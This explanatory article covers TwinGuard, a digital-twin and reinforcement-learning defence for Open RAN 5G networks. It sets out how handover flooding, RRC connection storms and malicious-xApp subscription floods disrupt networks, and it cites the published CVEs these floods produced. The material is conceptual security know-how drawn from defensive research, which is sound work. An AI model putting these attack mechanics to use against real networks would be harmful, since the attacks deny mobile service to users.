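# TwinGuard: an AI defence that stops 5G cyberattacks in under a tenth of a second

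## What was announced, and what kind of network does it protect?

TwinGuard is an experimental defence against cyberattacks on 5G mobile networks. It combines a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network kept up to date with live data, with an artificial intelligence (AI) program that learns from the results of its actions. The University of Surrey, in England, announced the system on 10 March 2026 under the headline *AI-powered defence system stops 5G cyber-attacks in a fraction of a second*. The central claim is that TwinGuard detected and blocked attacks in under 100 milliseconds (a tenth of a second) in two test environments, neither of which was a live network. Gupta, O'Driscoll and six colleagues (2025) had already presented the system in a six-page paper, *TwinGuard*, at IEEE TrustCom, a conference on security and trust in computing held in Guiyang, China, from 14 to 17 November 2025.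 The paper appeared in IEEE Xplore, the publisher's online library, on 2 February 2026, according to the copy of the press release on the science news service AlphaGalileo.

Unlike an ordinary simulation, a digital twin keeps receiving data from the thing it copies. *DT for O-RAN Towards 6G*, by Nguyen, Vien and colleagues, describes a mobile network twin as a virtual model of part or all of the radio equipment, covering the base stations' functions, their hardware and the phones that connect to them. Surrey's twin updates every few milliseconds.

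In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many rounds it learns to favour actions that bring higher rewards, so nobody has to specify the right response to each situation. Mohammad Shojafar, one of TwinGuard's authors, said in the press release that the AI learns from the virtual network what normal activity looks like, so it can spot trouble early.

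### From a phone to the core network

A mobile network has two main parts. The core network identifies subscribers and connects them to the internet and to other phones. The radio access network (RAN), made up of the base stations and their software, links phones to the core. TwinGuard protects a particular kind of RAN.

Suppose a phone uploads a photo. A radio unit close to the antenna receives the signal, does the first stage of processing, and passes the result to a distributed unit, which recovers the data. The distributed unit also contains the scheduler, the software that sets how much each phone may send or receive in each short interval. The distributed unit sends the data to a central unit, which decrypts them and forwards them to the core. *RAN Internals*, a chapter of the online textbook *5G Mobile Networks*, calls the link between the radio and distributed units the fronthaul,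 the link between the distributed and central units the midhaul, and the link between the central unit and the core the backhaul.

Distance matters most on the fronthaul. A distributed unit has to be within about a millisecond of its radio units because the scheduler needs current readings of radio conditions, which change constantly. The central unit can be farther away, so it can run in a data centre and serve several distributed units, each with several radio units.

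Control-plane messages are a second kind of traffic, sent alongside the photo. They set up the phone's connection, change its settings and close it. They also arrange handover, the transfer of the connection from one cell (the area that one set of radio equipment covers) to another as the phone's owner moves. The central unit has a separate component for these messages. Users never see them, but a network that cannot process them cannot connect anyone, however much radio capacity it has left.

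### Why operators wanted to open the base station

Operators traditionally bought all of this as one sealed product from one of a few suppliers. *Understanding O-RAN*, a detailed tutorial by Polese, Bonati and colleagues (2022), explains that this meant operators could not tune the equipment to local traffic, base stations coordinated poorly with one another, and operators had few options for adding equipment from other suppliers.

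Open RAN, or O-RAN, separates the radio, distributed and central units and connects them through published interfaces, so a different company can supply each one. The distributed and central units become software that can run on ordinary servers. The radio unit keeps only a few simple functions, which makes it cheap and easy to install.

The specifications come from the O-RAN Alliance, which formed in 2018 out of two earlier industry groups. According to the textbook *5G Mobile Networks*, equipment vendors had come to dominate 3GPP, the existing standards body for mobile networks, and operators, including founding members AT&T and China Mobile, wanted their own body to break the vendors' hold. The textbook leaves open whether they will succeed. Adoption has been gradual so far, but Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G*, cite a forecast from the industry association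 5G Americas of about 1.3 million Open RAN base stations by the end of the decade.

### What the controller does about a crowded cell

Each base station has traditionally handled jobs such as load balancing and handover using only information about its own surroundings. But moving a phone out of one cell adds load to another, so a decision that helps one cell can be bad for the network. O-RAN therefore adds a component that has information about a wider area.

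The near-real-time controller is a software platform that collects measurements from many base stations and sends commands back to them. One controller can affect service for hundreds or thousands of phones. Its decisions come from xApps, which are applications that run on the controller and are often supplied by third parties. The E2 interface links the controller to the distributed and central units. It carries telemetry to the controller, a stream of measurements such as the number of connected phones, the load on each cell and the data rate.

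For a paper on sharing load between distributed units, Bashar, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) at Virginia Tech built a small working network with two overlapping cells, open-source software and two shop-bought phones. An xApp on the controller could move one phone between the cells, while the other stayed in one cell and supplied a varying load.

Both phones begin on the first cell. Once a second, each distributed unit reports over E2 the share of the cell's resource blocks in use and the amount of data waiting in the buffer for transmission. A resource block is a small slice of radio capacity that the scheduler hands out. The team wanted both figures because a cell can be busy without being overloaded, and the backlog shows how much demand it has yet to serve.

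If more than 90% of the blocks are in use and the backlog exceeds 5 megabits for ten seconds, the xApp selects the second cell as the target and sends a handover command over E2. The central unit carries out the transfer, and both cells then carry traffic. The xApp brings the phone back once use of the first cell has stayed below 50% and its backlog below 1 megabit for ten seconds. Without the ten-second waits, a brief burst of traffic could send the phone back and forth between cells.

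None of this starts until the xApp has arranged its supply of telemetry. It does so through a subscription, a request for particular reports from particular units. *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (2025) describes what can then pass over E2:

- A report carries measurements from a unit to the controller.
- An insert message goes the same way, but the unit pauses its handling of a call and waits for guidance.
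- A control message goes from the controller to the unit and starts or continues some process there. The handover command at Virginia Tech was one of these.

The E2 interface also supports policy messages, with which the controller sets a parameter for a function in the unit.

Larger designs divide the work among several xApps. In the traffic-steering system that *Rogue Cell* (2025) examines, one xApp writes telemetry into a database, and a second searches it every 10 milliseconds for phones with unusual service quality. The second xApp sends a list of those phones to a steering xApp, and a fourth gives the steering xApp a forecast of the service each phone would receive in neighbouring cells. The steering xApp then either keeps each phone in its current cell or hands it over to another. Because each step uses the output of the one before, a false measurement at the start can cause a wrong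 handover.

Researchers were already using reinforcement learning to steer network traffic before TwinGuard applied it to stopping attacks. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) cites results in which learned steering policies beat conventional ones on throughput, delay and load balance.

### Where a tenth of a second fits

O-RAN sorts its decisions into three control loops, each a repeating cycle of measurement, decision and action. The times below come from a 2026 survey by Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, *From Telemetry to Intelligence*. Chuan Heng Foh is an author of both the survey and the TwinGuard paper.

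| Control loop | Length of a cycle | Where it runs | Typical decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Under 10 ms | In the distributed or central unit | Which phone transmits next |
| Near-real-time | 10 ms to 1 s | xApps on the near-real-time controller | Whether to move a phone to another cell |
| Non-real-time | Over 1 s | A separate, slower controller | What policies the faster controller should follow |

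The slower controller has data on the whole network and its history. It trains AI models and passes guidance to the near-real-time controller. The fastest loop remains largely closed to outside software. In 2022 Polese and colleagues noted that the specifications left loops under 10 milliseconds for further study, and Mayhoub and colleagues still describe applications for that loop as a research proposal. The O-RAN Alliance allows each loop's timing to vary with the use, and the two slower loops can overlap.

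A response in under 100 milliseconds falls towards the fast end of the near-real-time loop. The Virginia Tech xApp could not have come close to that speed, because its telemetry reports were one second apart. A defence this fast needs much more frequent data. FlexRIC, the open-source controller in one of TwinGuard's two test environments, has a default reporting period of 10 milliseconds, which allows about ten reports in a tenth of a second. *Power-Efficient RAN Intelligent Controllers Through Optimized KPI Monitoring* (2025) records more than 15 megabytes of data per second from 26 connected units at that rate, with only seven quantities in each report.

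In the press release, Neha Gupta, TwinGuard's developer, also gave a faster figure of under 10 milliseconds for stopping attacks. Taken literally, that is faster than the near-real-time loop and shorter than the interval between reports at FlexRIC's default rate. The university did not explain the difference between the two figures, which may well be measured from different starting points.

### More ways in, and more tools for defenders

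O-RAN has many more places where outside software can connect than a sealed base station does. The O-RAN Alliance acknowledges this in its *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), which says that the attack surface, meaning the points where an attacker can try to get in, "expands considerably". This is partly because O-RAN adds new components and interfaces. Its virtualised software, open-source code and AI models also bring weaknesses of their own. The Alliance has responded by building on zero-trust principles, which means that designers trust no component merely because of its position in the network and assume that an attacker may already be inside.

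That assumption is sensible for xApps, because an xApp may come from a company the operator knows little about, yet it receives telemetry and can send commands that move people's phones. The underlying code can also be weak. *Open RAN*, a study by Salim and Lin for the security company Trend Micro, describes two flaws affecting E2 in the O-RAN Software Community's reference controller, which belongs to the same family of software that ran the Virginia Tech experiment. One flaw came from insufficient access control and the other from mishandled messages. An attacker who exploited E2 could make its services unavailable or cause them to malfunction. A commercial controller need not contain the same flaws, but it could inherit them if its developers started from the reference code.

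The two attacks in Surrey's tests misuse functions that the network needs every day. One sends a flood of fake handover signals, and the other uses a malicious xApp to bombard the controller with subscription requests.

Openness also helps defenders. Liang and Zhang find that a closed network presents a smaller target but depends on its supplier for security. If the supplier is slow to issue an update, the operator can do little but wait. In an open network, the operator can patch or isolate one component without overhauling the rest, and can install detection software from any company as an xApp. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025) similarly argues that vendor-specific restrictions made attacks hard to detect in older networks, whereas software on the near-real-time controller can inspect control-plane messages and act on them. TwinGuard needs this kind of openness because a digital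 twin is only as current as the data it receives from the network.

The near-real-time loop is still poorly protected. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework* (2025), by Shojafar and other researchers, appeared a month after the TrustCom conference and called the loop's security "insufficiently addressed". They were concerned about threats that occur while the loop is running, when an operator cannot simply take the controller offline to look for the cause.

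## How do the two attacks work?

Handover flooding and E2 subscription flooding are both denial-of-service attacks. They give part of the network more work than it can handle, so it stops serving legitimate users. A defence cannot block all handovers or subscription requests, because the network needs them.

### A normal handover

A connected phone measures the signal from its own cell and from the neighbouring cells. If a neighbour becomes stronger by a set margin and stays that way for a set time, the network moves the phone. Xing, Yoo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Criticality of Integrity Protection in 5G Fronthaul Networks*, recorded the messages involved on a test network built from commercial equipment. When one phone moved between two cells of the same distributed unit, that unit and the central unit exchanged seven messages:

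1. The distributed unit forwards the phone's measurement report to the central unit.
2. The central unit decides on a handover and asks the distributed unit to change the phone's context, which is the stored record of its connection and of the resources reserved for it.
3. The distributed unit confirms the change.
4. The central unit sends the phone its new settings by way of the distributed unit.
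5. The phone replies that it has applied them.
6. The central unit asks for a second change to the context.
7. The distributed unit confirms again.

This is a trivial amount of work for one phone, but the central unit must carry out the same few steps for every handover, whether or not the phone needed to move.

### Forcing handovers

Xing and colleagues placed a server on the fronthaul, between the radio units and the distributed unit, and altered the signals passing through it. The phones saw their own cell's signal weaken and the neighbouring cell's signal strengthen. They accurately reported what they received, and the central unit moved them to the neighbouring cell. When the researchers reversed the relative signal strengths, the phones moved back. Checking that each report came from a genuine phone would not have helped, because genuine phones sent the reports.

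Four phones produced more than 2,500 messages a minute, and the message rate grew in proportion to the number of phones. The team tested only up to four, but they cite measurements showing that a real cell typically has more than 40 active phones. If the growth stayed proportional, two such cells would produce about 50,000 messages a minute, or some 800 a second.

The central unit will probably run out of processing capacity before the network runs out of radio capacity. Because one central unit serves many distributed units, phones in cells the attacker never touched can also lose service. Xing and colleagues measured load by counting messages. They did not report driving the central unit to failure, so their result does not show how much load a commercial central unit can take.

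There is some direct evidence that storms harm users. In *RadioShield*, Abed Zadeh, Siniarski and colleagues ran storms on a physical test network at University College Dublin. In one scenario, they forced handovers by repeatedly making one of two distributed units unavailable. In another, devices kept disconnecting and reconnecting. During the attacks, the phones transferred less data and a larger share of transmissions contained errors. The researchers also point out that splitting the base station makes storms worse, because its parts must exchange extra messages to complete each procedure.

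*A New Sub-Use Case for Signaling Storm Attack in Open RAN* (Mayhoub, Chatzimiltis and colleagues, 2025) is a closer source for TwinGuard's work on malicious handovers than the fronthaul experiment. The paper, which shares two authors with TwinGuard, Shojafar and Foh, described in November 2024 how an attacker could cause a surge of handovers by compromising radio units or the power sockets that feed them. Its starting point was that Open RAN can move everything except the radio unit indoors, which leaves the radio unit exposed. If a radio unit restarts, all its phones need another cell at once. Some will hand over, and others will have to register with the network again. The paper proposed this as a new type of signalling storm, a threat already among the O-RAN Alliance's use cases.

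The 2024 paper was not the first to use handovers in an attack, as Xing and colleagues had published their own method three months earlier. The University of Surrey describes the attack in TwinGuard's tests as fake signals aimed at the system that manages connections between masts. That sounds more like the fronthaul method than a radio unit losing power, but the description is too brief to be sure.

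A train full of passengers can also cause a burst of handovers. Xing and colleagues mention a similar surge when a plane lands and everyone's phone connects at once. An operator looking only at message counts would have trouble telling such events from an attack and could therefore raise false alarms.

### The storm of connection requests

Most published tests of signalling storms do not use forced handovers. Of the eight earlier lines of research that Abed Zadeh and colleagues compare, only the one by Mayhoub and colleagues does. The most common alternative in recent O-RAN studies is the RRC signalling storm, named after Radio Resource Control, the protocol that sets up and manages a phone's connection.

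*StormShield* (Giustini, Lacava and colleagues, 2026) describes how a phone normally connects. The phone announces itself, and the base station replies with timing information and permission to transmit. The phone then asks for a connection, and the base station creates a context for it and sends the connection settings. The network begins to check the phone's identity only after the phone sends its confirmation. A malicious device stops just before the confirmation and starts again as if it were a new phone. Each attempt leaves a half-open connection that occupies a place until the base station clears it. Because the device's temporary identifier changes every time, the base station cannot easily tell that the requests come from one source.

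A single malicious device can fill all the places within seconds. Abou Hasna and El Falou (2026), in *Experimental Validation and Mitigation of RRC Storm Attacks in 5G Cellular Networks*, tested one against a base station transmitting over real radios. The device filled 16 places in 0.65 seconds and, after they raised the limit, 90 places in 3.61 seconds. An ordinary phone then failed to connect despite several attempts. In an earlier test on an emulated network, *RRC Signaling Storm Detection in O-RAN* (2025) found that detection within 90 milliseconds left 60 milliseconds before the base station became unavailable, which means it failed after about 150 milliseconds.

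The same storm can also overload the central unit. Rouili, Xiao and colleagues describe in *RAID* how bursts of connection requests fill its processing pipeline. Phones wait only briefly for a reply at this stage, so many connections fail because the reply comes too late.

Handover flooding, by contrast, acts on phones that have already connected and proved their identity. No half-open connections pile up, so a defence that counts them would miss it. The two attacks can still look alike in network traffic. When Abed Zadeh and colleagues trained classifiers on this traffic, the best one detected attacks about 98% of the time, but none reached 60% at telling normal traffic, handover storms and reconnection storms apart. Measurements taken closer to the radio separated the three far better. Good results against connection requests are therefore weak evidence that a defence can handle forced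 handovers.

### Flooding with subscriptions

The second attack starts inside the controller. When an xApp sends a subscription request, the controller passes it to the base station over E2. If the base station accepts, it sends reports until the subscription ends, so one short request can create a lot of later work.

Klement, Brighente and colleagues (2025), in *Endless Subscriptions*, studied what happens when an xApp sends subscription requests without stopping. The subscription manager in the O-RAN Software Community's controller can have only one subscription exchange in progress with a base station at a time. Other requests have to wait, and enough of them turn the subscription manager into a bottleneck. Neither that controller nor FlexRIC limited how many requests an xApp could send, because their designers had assumed that every xApp would behave as specified.

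FlexRIC, which also controlled one of TwinGuard's test networks, stopped working within seconds. The flood delayed replies from the base station until a waiting period expired, and FlexRIC's developers had written the software to stop when that happened. Stopping at the first sign of trouble makes programming errors easier to find, but here it let an attacker switch off the controller. The flood also roughly doubled the processing power used by the distributed and central units, because they were trying to send reports for all the subscriptions.

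Restarting the controller alone did not help, because it immediately tried to work through the backlog. Klement and colleagues restored normal operation only by restarting the controller, the central unit and the distributed unit together. The attack had blocked new users and probably left existing connections intact, but the full restart would cut those connections too.

The reference controller failed in different ways depending on its version. In one release, a simulated base station crashed about 22 seconds after the malicious xApp started. About four seconds after the base station restarted, the controller component that manages connections to base stations also crashed. The next release kept running, but the flood of requests often prevented new base stations from connecting, and fewer connections succeeded as the number of requests rose. An attack on that version could do the most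 damage after a routine software update, when a restarted base station must reconnect to the controller.

These findings led to three entries in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of software flaws. CVE-2024-34034 covers the FlexRIC crash, CVE-2024-34035 the crash in the earlier release of the reference controller, and CVE-2024-34036 the blocked connections in the later one. FlexRIC's developers proposed a fix, but the flood still worked when Klement and colleagues tested the fix. They add that some customer projects already use the software, so the problem extends beyond laboratories.

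An attacker can send too many valid requests or send a badly formed one. Giustini and colleagues list both among known attacks on E2 subscriptions, and note that malformed messages can crash the part of the controller where E2 connections end. The message-handling flaw from Salim and Lin, mentioned earlier, is the same kind of weakness. Software that checks the form of each message may catch a malformed one, but every message in a flood can pass that check.

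The base station may fail before the controller does. In *VOTA*, Liu, Le and colleagues (2025) flooded a base station at Eindhoven University of Technology with more requests than it could process while it was transmitting over the air to commercial 5G modems. The base station crashed and data rates fell sharply in both directions, so users who were already connected lost service. A second base station on the same computer kept working normally, which was the result the team most wanted because their paper is about running several experiments on shared equipment.

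Liu and colleagues measured the time to failure but did not publish an exact figure. They report that the base station had a processing window "on the order of a few seconds", after which it crashed or stopped responding if requests were still outstanding. The controller and the base station ran in the same software container, with almost no network delay between them, and the base station was a single program rather than split into central and distributed units. The experiment confirms that a subscription flood can take a working radio cell off the air, but the timing may differ in an operator's network.

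### Why a tenth of a second could matter

An example with invented figures shows why a fast response helps. Suppose a controller can process 1,000 messages a second and normally receives 300. Its queue holds up to 2,000 messages, and the controller discards any that arrive when the queue is full. An attacker adds 5,000 messages a second.

The controller receives 5,300 messages a second and processes 1,000, so its queue grows by 4,300 a second. The queue holds 2,000 messages and fills in about 0.47 seconds. After that, the controller discards roughly four out of every five messages. If it cannot distinguish legitimate messages from malicious ones, only about 57 of the 300 legitimate messages get through each second, and those wait two seconds in the queue.

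If a defence stops the attack after 0.1 seconds, 430 messages are waiting. The controller can handle 700 messages a second on top of its normal load, so it clears the queue in about 0.6 seconds. No messages are lost, but some arrive up to 0.43 seconds late.

| Attack stops after | Messages waiting | Time to clear the queue | Messages discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 43 | 0.06 s | 0 |
| 0.1 s | 430 | 0.6 s | 0 |
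| 0.5 s | 2,000 | 2.9 s | 150 |
| 1 s | 2,000 | 2.9 s | 2,300 |

In this example, the important thing is to respond before the queue fills. Cutting the response time from 1 second to 0.1 saves every message that the controller would have thrown away, while cutting it further to 0.01 shortens a delay that many users would not notice. A weaker attack leaves more time to respond. An attacker who added only 800 messages a second would need 20 seconds to fill the queue, but the attack would also be harder to spot against normal traffic.

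Flooding does more harm in real systems than in this model. A phone that gets no answer tries again, which adds to the load before the network has recovered. Software may also crash long before it runs out of room, as FlexRIC did, and stopping the flood then does not restore the service.

The published experiments suggest that some attacks require a much faster response than others. The emulated connection-request storm disabled a base station in about 150 milliseconds, so a defence that takes 100 milliseconds has little time to spare. The subscription floods took from a few seconds to 22 seconds to cause a crash, so a one-second response might have been enough, although a stronger flood or a busier controller would leave less time. Neither Xing and colleagues nor Abed Zadeh and colleagues report how long forced handovers take to cause a failure, so it is hard to judge how much of TwinGuard's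 speed is needed against them.

### What the attacker needs first

A stranger with an ordinary phone cannot launch either attack. To force handovers, an attacker must control a radio unit, its power supply, the link behind it, or the computer that runs a distributed unit. Physical access is easier than it sounds, since operators put this equipment on rooftops, on pavements and in basements. Xing and colleagues also consider dishonest employees, and suppliers who hide a backdoor in the equipment before delivery. Abed Zadeh and colleagues include attackers who control many infected phones with valid subscriptions. The connection-request storm requires only one modified radio device within range, and no subscription.

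A subscription flood needs an xApp already running on the controller. Its developer could be malicious, or an outsider could break into an honest company's xApp. Klement and colleagues add that operators can share radio equipment, and one might install a malicious xApp to make a rival's service look bad. They found no existing safeguard that checks an xApp for malicious intent before installation. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026), which maps practical attacks on these networks, calls E2 "a critical attack vector" and notes that operators can encrypt it with some loss of speed. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading or altering the traffic, but an installed xApp is authorised to use E2, so its requests would still go through.

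Both attacks can slow a service, block new connections or take cells off the air, but neither lets anyone listen to calls. In the fronthaul attack, the attacker changes only the signal that carries the user's data, which stay encrypted between the phone and the central unit. A subscription flood gives the attacker no access to the content of calls or messages. The xApp behind it may still receive sensitive telemetry, such as signal measurements that help to locate a phone, but it could collect those more easily by behaving normally and staying unnoticed.

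## How do a digital twin and a learning agent stop an attack?

The University of Surrey has described TwinGuard's design only in outline. In that description, a digital twin updates every few milliseconds, and an agent learns normal behaviour from the twin and chooses how to respond. The university's announcement does not specify the measurements the agent receives, the responses it can choose from, the reward or the learning algorithm. Other research on O-RAN shows what each part of such a system has to do and where it can go wrong.

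### Once around the loop

If a malicious xApp starts flooding the controller with subscription requests, the defence can act only on measurements it has already subscribed to. On the virtual O-RAN test platform described in *ONDT* (2026), an xApp finds out which base station units are connected, then subscribes to the measurements it needs and stores each value with labels for the cell and unit. Each value covers a whole reporting interval, according to *LiQSS* (2026), a paper on forecasting network measurements. A 5-millisecond burst can therefore look mild in a report that covers a second.

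Base station reports may show this attack late, because the flood starts inside the controller. A defence would also need the controller's count of requests from each xApp.

The twin then updates its copy of the network, which records how many phones each cell serves, how busy the cell is, and how many requests are waiting. The agent reads the state from this copy. The state is a list of numbers that should contain everything relevant to the decision. It needs some recent history or a rate of change as well as the current queue length, because a queue of 100 messages may be growing or shrinking.

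Next, the agent picks an action. It might allow the requests, limit their rate or block the xApp. The controller can refuse an xApp's requests by itself, but to respond to forced handovers it would probably have to send the base station a command over E2.

Such a command can fail without anyone noticing. In *OpenTwin*, Zhang, Hossen and colleagues (2026) built a digital twin to check xApps' commands and tested it with open-source 5G software. In one software package, the base station could report success over E2 even though its scheduler had changed nothing. The same byte of the reply also had different meanings in two versions of the E2 protocol. The next round of telemetry is a better check than the base station's reply. If the queue is still growing, the agent can choose a stronger action.

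One turn of the loop can take less than 5 milliseconds. *Toward Native ISAC Support in O-RAN Architectures for 6G* (2026), a paper on using mobile networks as sensors, measured a loop with a report every 10 milliseconds. The median delay was 3.9 milliseconds for telemetry, 0.7 for commands and 4.6 for the whole loop. These figures appear to exclude the wait for the next report, which can add up to 10 milliseconds. The first response would then typically come 5 to 15 milliseconds after the first attack message, even if the agent recognised the attack at once. At that reporting rate, Surrey's faster figure of under 10 milliseconds would require the attack to begin shortly before a report. A limit of 100 milliseconds leaves time to compare several reports before acting.

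### How the agent learns what to do

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* treats network security as a series of decisions in which the agent balances protection, uninterrupted service and resource use. Each decision affects later ones. For example, if the agent blocks an xApp, it receives no more requests from that xApp, and so no more evidence of whether the xApp was malicious.

In the standard mathematics, the agent finds the network in a state sₜ at time step t and takes an action aₜ. It then receives a reward rₜ₊₁, and the network moves to a new state sₜ₊₁. The agent's goal is the largest discounted return Gₜ, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

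Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, each step of delay cuts the weight of a reward by 10%.

The right value of γ depends on how quickly an attack does its damage. If the agent makes a decision every 10 milliseconds and γ is 0.9, an outage one second away is 100 steps ahead and gets less than a thirty-thousandth of the weight of an immediate one, so the agent would have almost no incentive to prevent it. One of the subscription floods that Klement and colleagues ran took about 22 seconds to crash a base station. γ would have to be about 0.9995 to give that crash even a third of its full weight.

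Q-learning is a common way to learn from such rewards. The agent keeps an estimate, written Q(s, a), of the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then always takes the action with the highest estimate. After every step it corrects that estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward that followed, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in that state. The error, in square brackets, is what the step now appears to be worth minus the old estimate. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the agent corrects in each update.

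As an illustration, with invented numbers that do not come from TwinGuard, take an agent facing a surge of requests from one xApp. Its estimates are 2 for allowing the requests, 4 for limiting their rate and 3 for blocking the xApp. The designer has set α to 0.5 and γ to 0.9, and has chosen these rewards:

- +5 if the controller keeps working
- −2 if legitimate requests arrive late
- −8 if an honest xApp loses its service
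- −10 if the controller stops

The agent limits the rate. The controller keeps working but some legitimate requests are late, so the reward is 5 − 2 = 3. The queue is now shrinking, and the best action in this new state has an estimate of 6. The step therefore appears to be worth 3 + 0.9 × 6 = 8.4, which is 4.4 more than the old estimate of 4. The agent adds half of this difference to the old estimate, so the new estimate is 4 + 0.5 × 4.4 = 6.2.

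The table shows how each estimate would change if the agent tried that action once.

| Action | What happens | Reward | Best estimate in the new state | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | The controller stops | −10 | −4 | 2 | −5.8 |
| Limit the rate | Some legitimate requests are late | 3 | 6 | 4 | 6.2 |
| Block | The xApp turns out to be honest | −3 | 6 | 3 | 2.7 |

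The agent can learn little from one trial, but over many rounds its estimate for blocking would settle near the average of the good and bad outcomes. Blocking would therefore look better if most surges were attacks, or if the designer left out the penalty for cutting off an honest xApp. So the choice of rewards strongly affects how many false alarms the agent causes.

A table of estimates works only when there are few states. Telemetry can contain dozens of measurements that vary continuously, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to estimate Q, including for states the agent has never encountered.

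### Why train on a copy?

In the illustration, the agent learned that allowing the flood was a mistake only because the controller failed. Trial and error always carries this risk, because an agent that only takes the action with the highest estimate cannot discover that another is better. During training it must sometimes try actions that look bad, and on a live network customers would suffer the consequences.

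Engineers can let the agent fail in a digital twin because no real users lose service. They can run the same flood attack thousands of times, change its strength, and mix in harmless surges in traffic, such as those from a trainload of passengers. This practice requires realistic attacks, and some researchers are now building twins that generate them. In October 2026, a team from Universidad Carlos III de Madrid presented SAURON, a twin that generates 5G traffic and threats without training data for the specific task, according to the research project PRIME-6G (2026). Liang and Zhang add that operators can test new security policies and AI models in a twin before installing them.

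A twin could also help while the network is running. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a network twin as a calibrated simulator that predicts the consequences of possible actions. Before blocking an xApp, the agent could try each option in the twin and compare the results.

A full network simulation can be too slow for checking every action. Zhang and colleagues needed about 123 seconds to simulate 8 seconds in a network of four cells and six phones. They therefore run the full simulation only to build or rebuild the twin, and use a much simpler model to check each action before it takes effect. Surrey's twin could not run a simulation that slow every few milliseconds. It may update a record of the network's condition, or use a faster model. Shojafar's comment that the AI learns from the virtual copy suggests that the team used the twin for training. The announcement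 does not mention testing each response on the twin before using it.

### Keeping the copy accurate

Like an ordinary simulator, OpenTwin lets an agent fail safely, but it takes its settings from the real network instead of using ones an engineer chose in advance. A trained model uses the network's telemetry to find simulator settings that would produce similar measurements. The system runs the simulator with those settings, compares the results with the real network, and adjusts the simulator's output each time a new report arrives. If a large gap persists, the system uses the model to find the settings again.

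Across seven network sizes, the continual adjustment cut the median error in the twin's measurements from 14.4–34.9% to 2.7–6.5%.

A twin can match a network's measurements even when its settings are wrong, because many combinations of settings produce the same measurements. As Zhang and colleagues improved their twin's match with the telemetry, only about four of eleven settings moved closer to their true values. Buffer size was the hardest to infer, with an average error above 100%. The buffer never came close to full, so its limit had no effect on the data. A flood does its damage by filling queues, so a twin with the wrong limits could match the network under normal traffic and then mispredict an attack. The buffer in this experiment held users' data rather than control messages, but the same problem could arise with either.

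Even a small mismatch can spoil what an agent learns. In *RAN Simulator Is NOT What You Need*, Le and Nikaein (2023) trained an agent at Eurecom, a research institute in France, to allocate radio capacity to factory vehicles that send video. To imitate a simulator, they took real base station software and changed only the rule that sets how densely to pack data into the radio signal. An agent trained on the altered copy did worse when tested on the original. Their own method, which trained the agent on the unaltered software, improved service quality by 16% and predictability by 19% over the alternatives. They concluded that engineers should not use simulators for this purpose at all, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one short demonstration.

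Real software keeps running while the agent computes its choice, but the mathematics assumes that the state stays the same during that time. Le and Nikaein aimed for a loop of under 2 milliseconds to make any change in the state negligible. When they slowed the loop to 10 milliseconds, the agent performed badly even in training.

More recent work still uses simulators. OpenTwin, for example, measures its simulator's error. In one test, the network being simulated ran OpenAirInterface, open-source 5G software that shares no code with the simulator. The average errors in four measurements were between 0.2% and 4.9% while conditions were steady. They were roughly 10% to 20% in runs where the traffic changed partway through, although one run in which a cell fell idle distorts those figures. A twin is probably least accurate just after a sudden change, when accuracy matters most for a defence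 against flooding.

Both teams used OpenAirInterface and FlexRIC, which also made up one of TwinGuard's test environments. An agent trained on that software might need retraining for a commercial base station that follows different rules.

Keeping a twin current also takes a lot of data. O-RAN nGRG (2024), the O-RAN Alliance's research group for future networks, describes a network twin as both high-fidelity and real-time, and both require more measurements. At FlexRIC's default reporting rate, 26 units already send more than 15 megabytes a second. *Power-Efficient RAN Intelligent Controllers Through Optimized KPI Monitoring* proposes merging duplicate requests, so that a base station sends a measurement once even if two xApps request it. In *AI-Enabled KPM Granularity Control xApp for O-RAN Digital Twins*, Huseynov, Erturk and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to set a separate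 measurement interval for each phone. In their experiments, this balanced the twin's accuracy against telemetry overhead better than fixed intervals or simple rules did.

Longer intervals between measurements make the most sense where little is happening, but an attack that begins there goes unreported until the next measurement. If reports are a second apart, the connection-request storm that disabled an emulated base station in about 150 milliseconds could do all its damage between two of them.

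### Signatures, anomalies and learned responses

A signature detector compares activity with known attack patterns. In December 2025, Shojafar and other researchers proposed a layered defence for the near-real-time loop, which includes a signature detector that inspects E2 messages. This kind of detector is fast, and an operator can look up which pattern triggered an alarm. But it will miss an attack that nobody has described yet and may miss a flood of valid messages.

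An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. It can catch a new attack, but it may also flag a harmless surge. It leaves the response to an operator or another program.

A learned policy selects a response directly from the state of the network, without having to determine first whether an attack is under way. In the illustration, limiting the rate was tolerable whether the xApp was malicious or just busy, so the agent could act before the evidence was clear. But training requires experience of real or simulated attacks, and a bad decision takes effect immediately.

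Surrey describes TwinGuard as using both anomaly detection and a learned policy. Anomaly detection lets a system notice a flood by comparing it with normal behaviour, but to choose a response, the agent must also have learned what each response leads to. The announcement does not explain how TwinGuard combines the two. One simple design could include a measure of abnormality in the state information the agent uses to choose a response.

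When the real network departs from a twin that represents normal behaviour, the network may have changed for a good reason, or someone may be attacking it. OpenTwin rebuilds the twin if the gap persists, which makes sense when the aim is to match the network. If a security twin did the same during an attack, it would soon reproduce the flood as normal activity and the anomaly would disappear. According to Surrey's announcement, hackers often escalate slowly, so the twin would have plenty of time to adapt. But a twin that never adapted would raise false alarms every time the operator added a cell.

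### Can it anticipate an attack?

Gupta said in the University of Surrey press release that TwinGuard's agent can "anticipate and stop" attacks, and the title of Gupta and colleagues' paper calls the defence "proactive". Sotiris Moschoyiannis, who led the research, was more modest in the same release, saying that networks can learn to recognise such behaviours "as they unfold", which is after the attack has begun.

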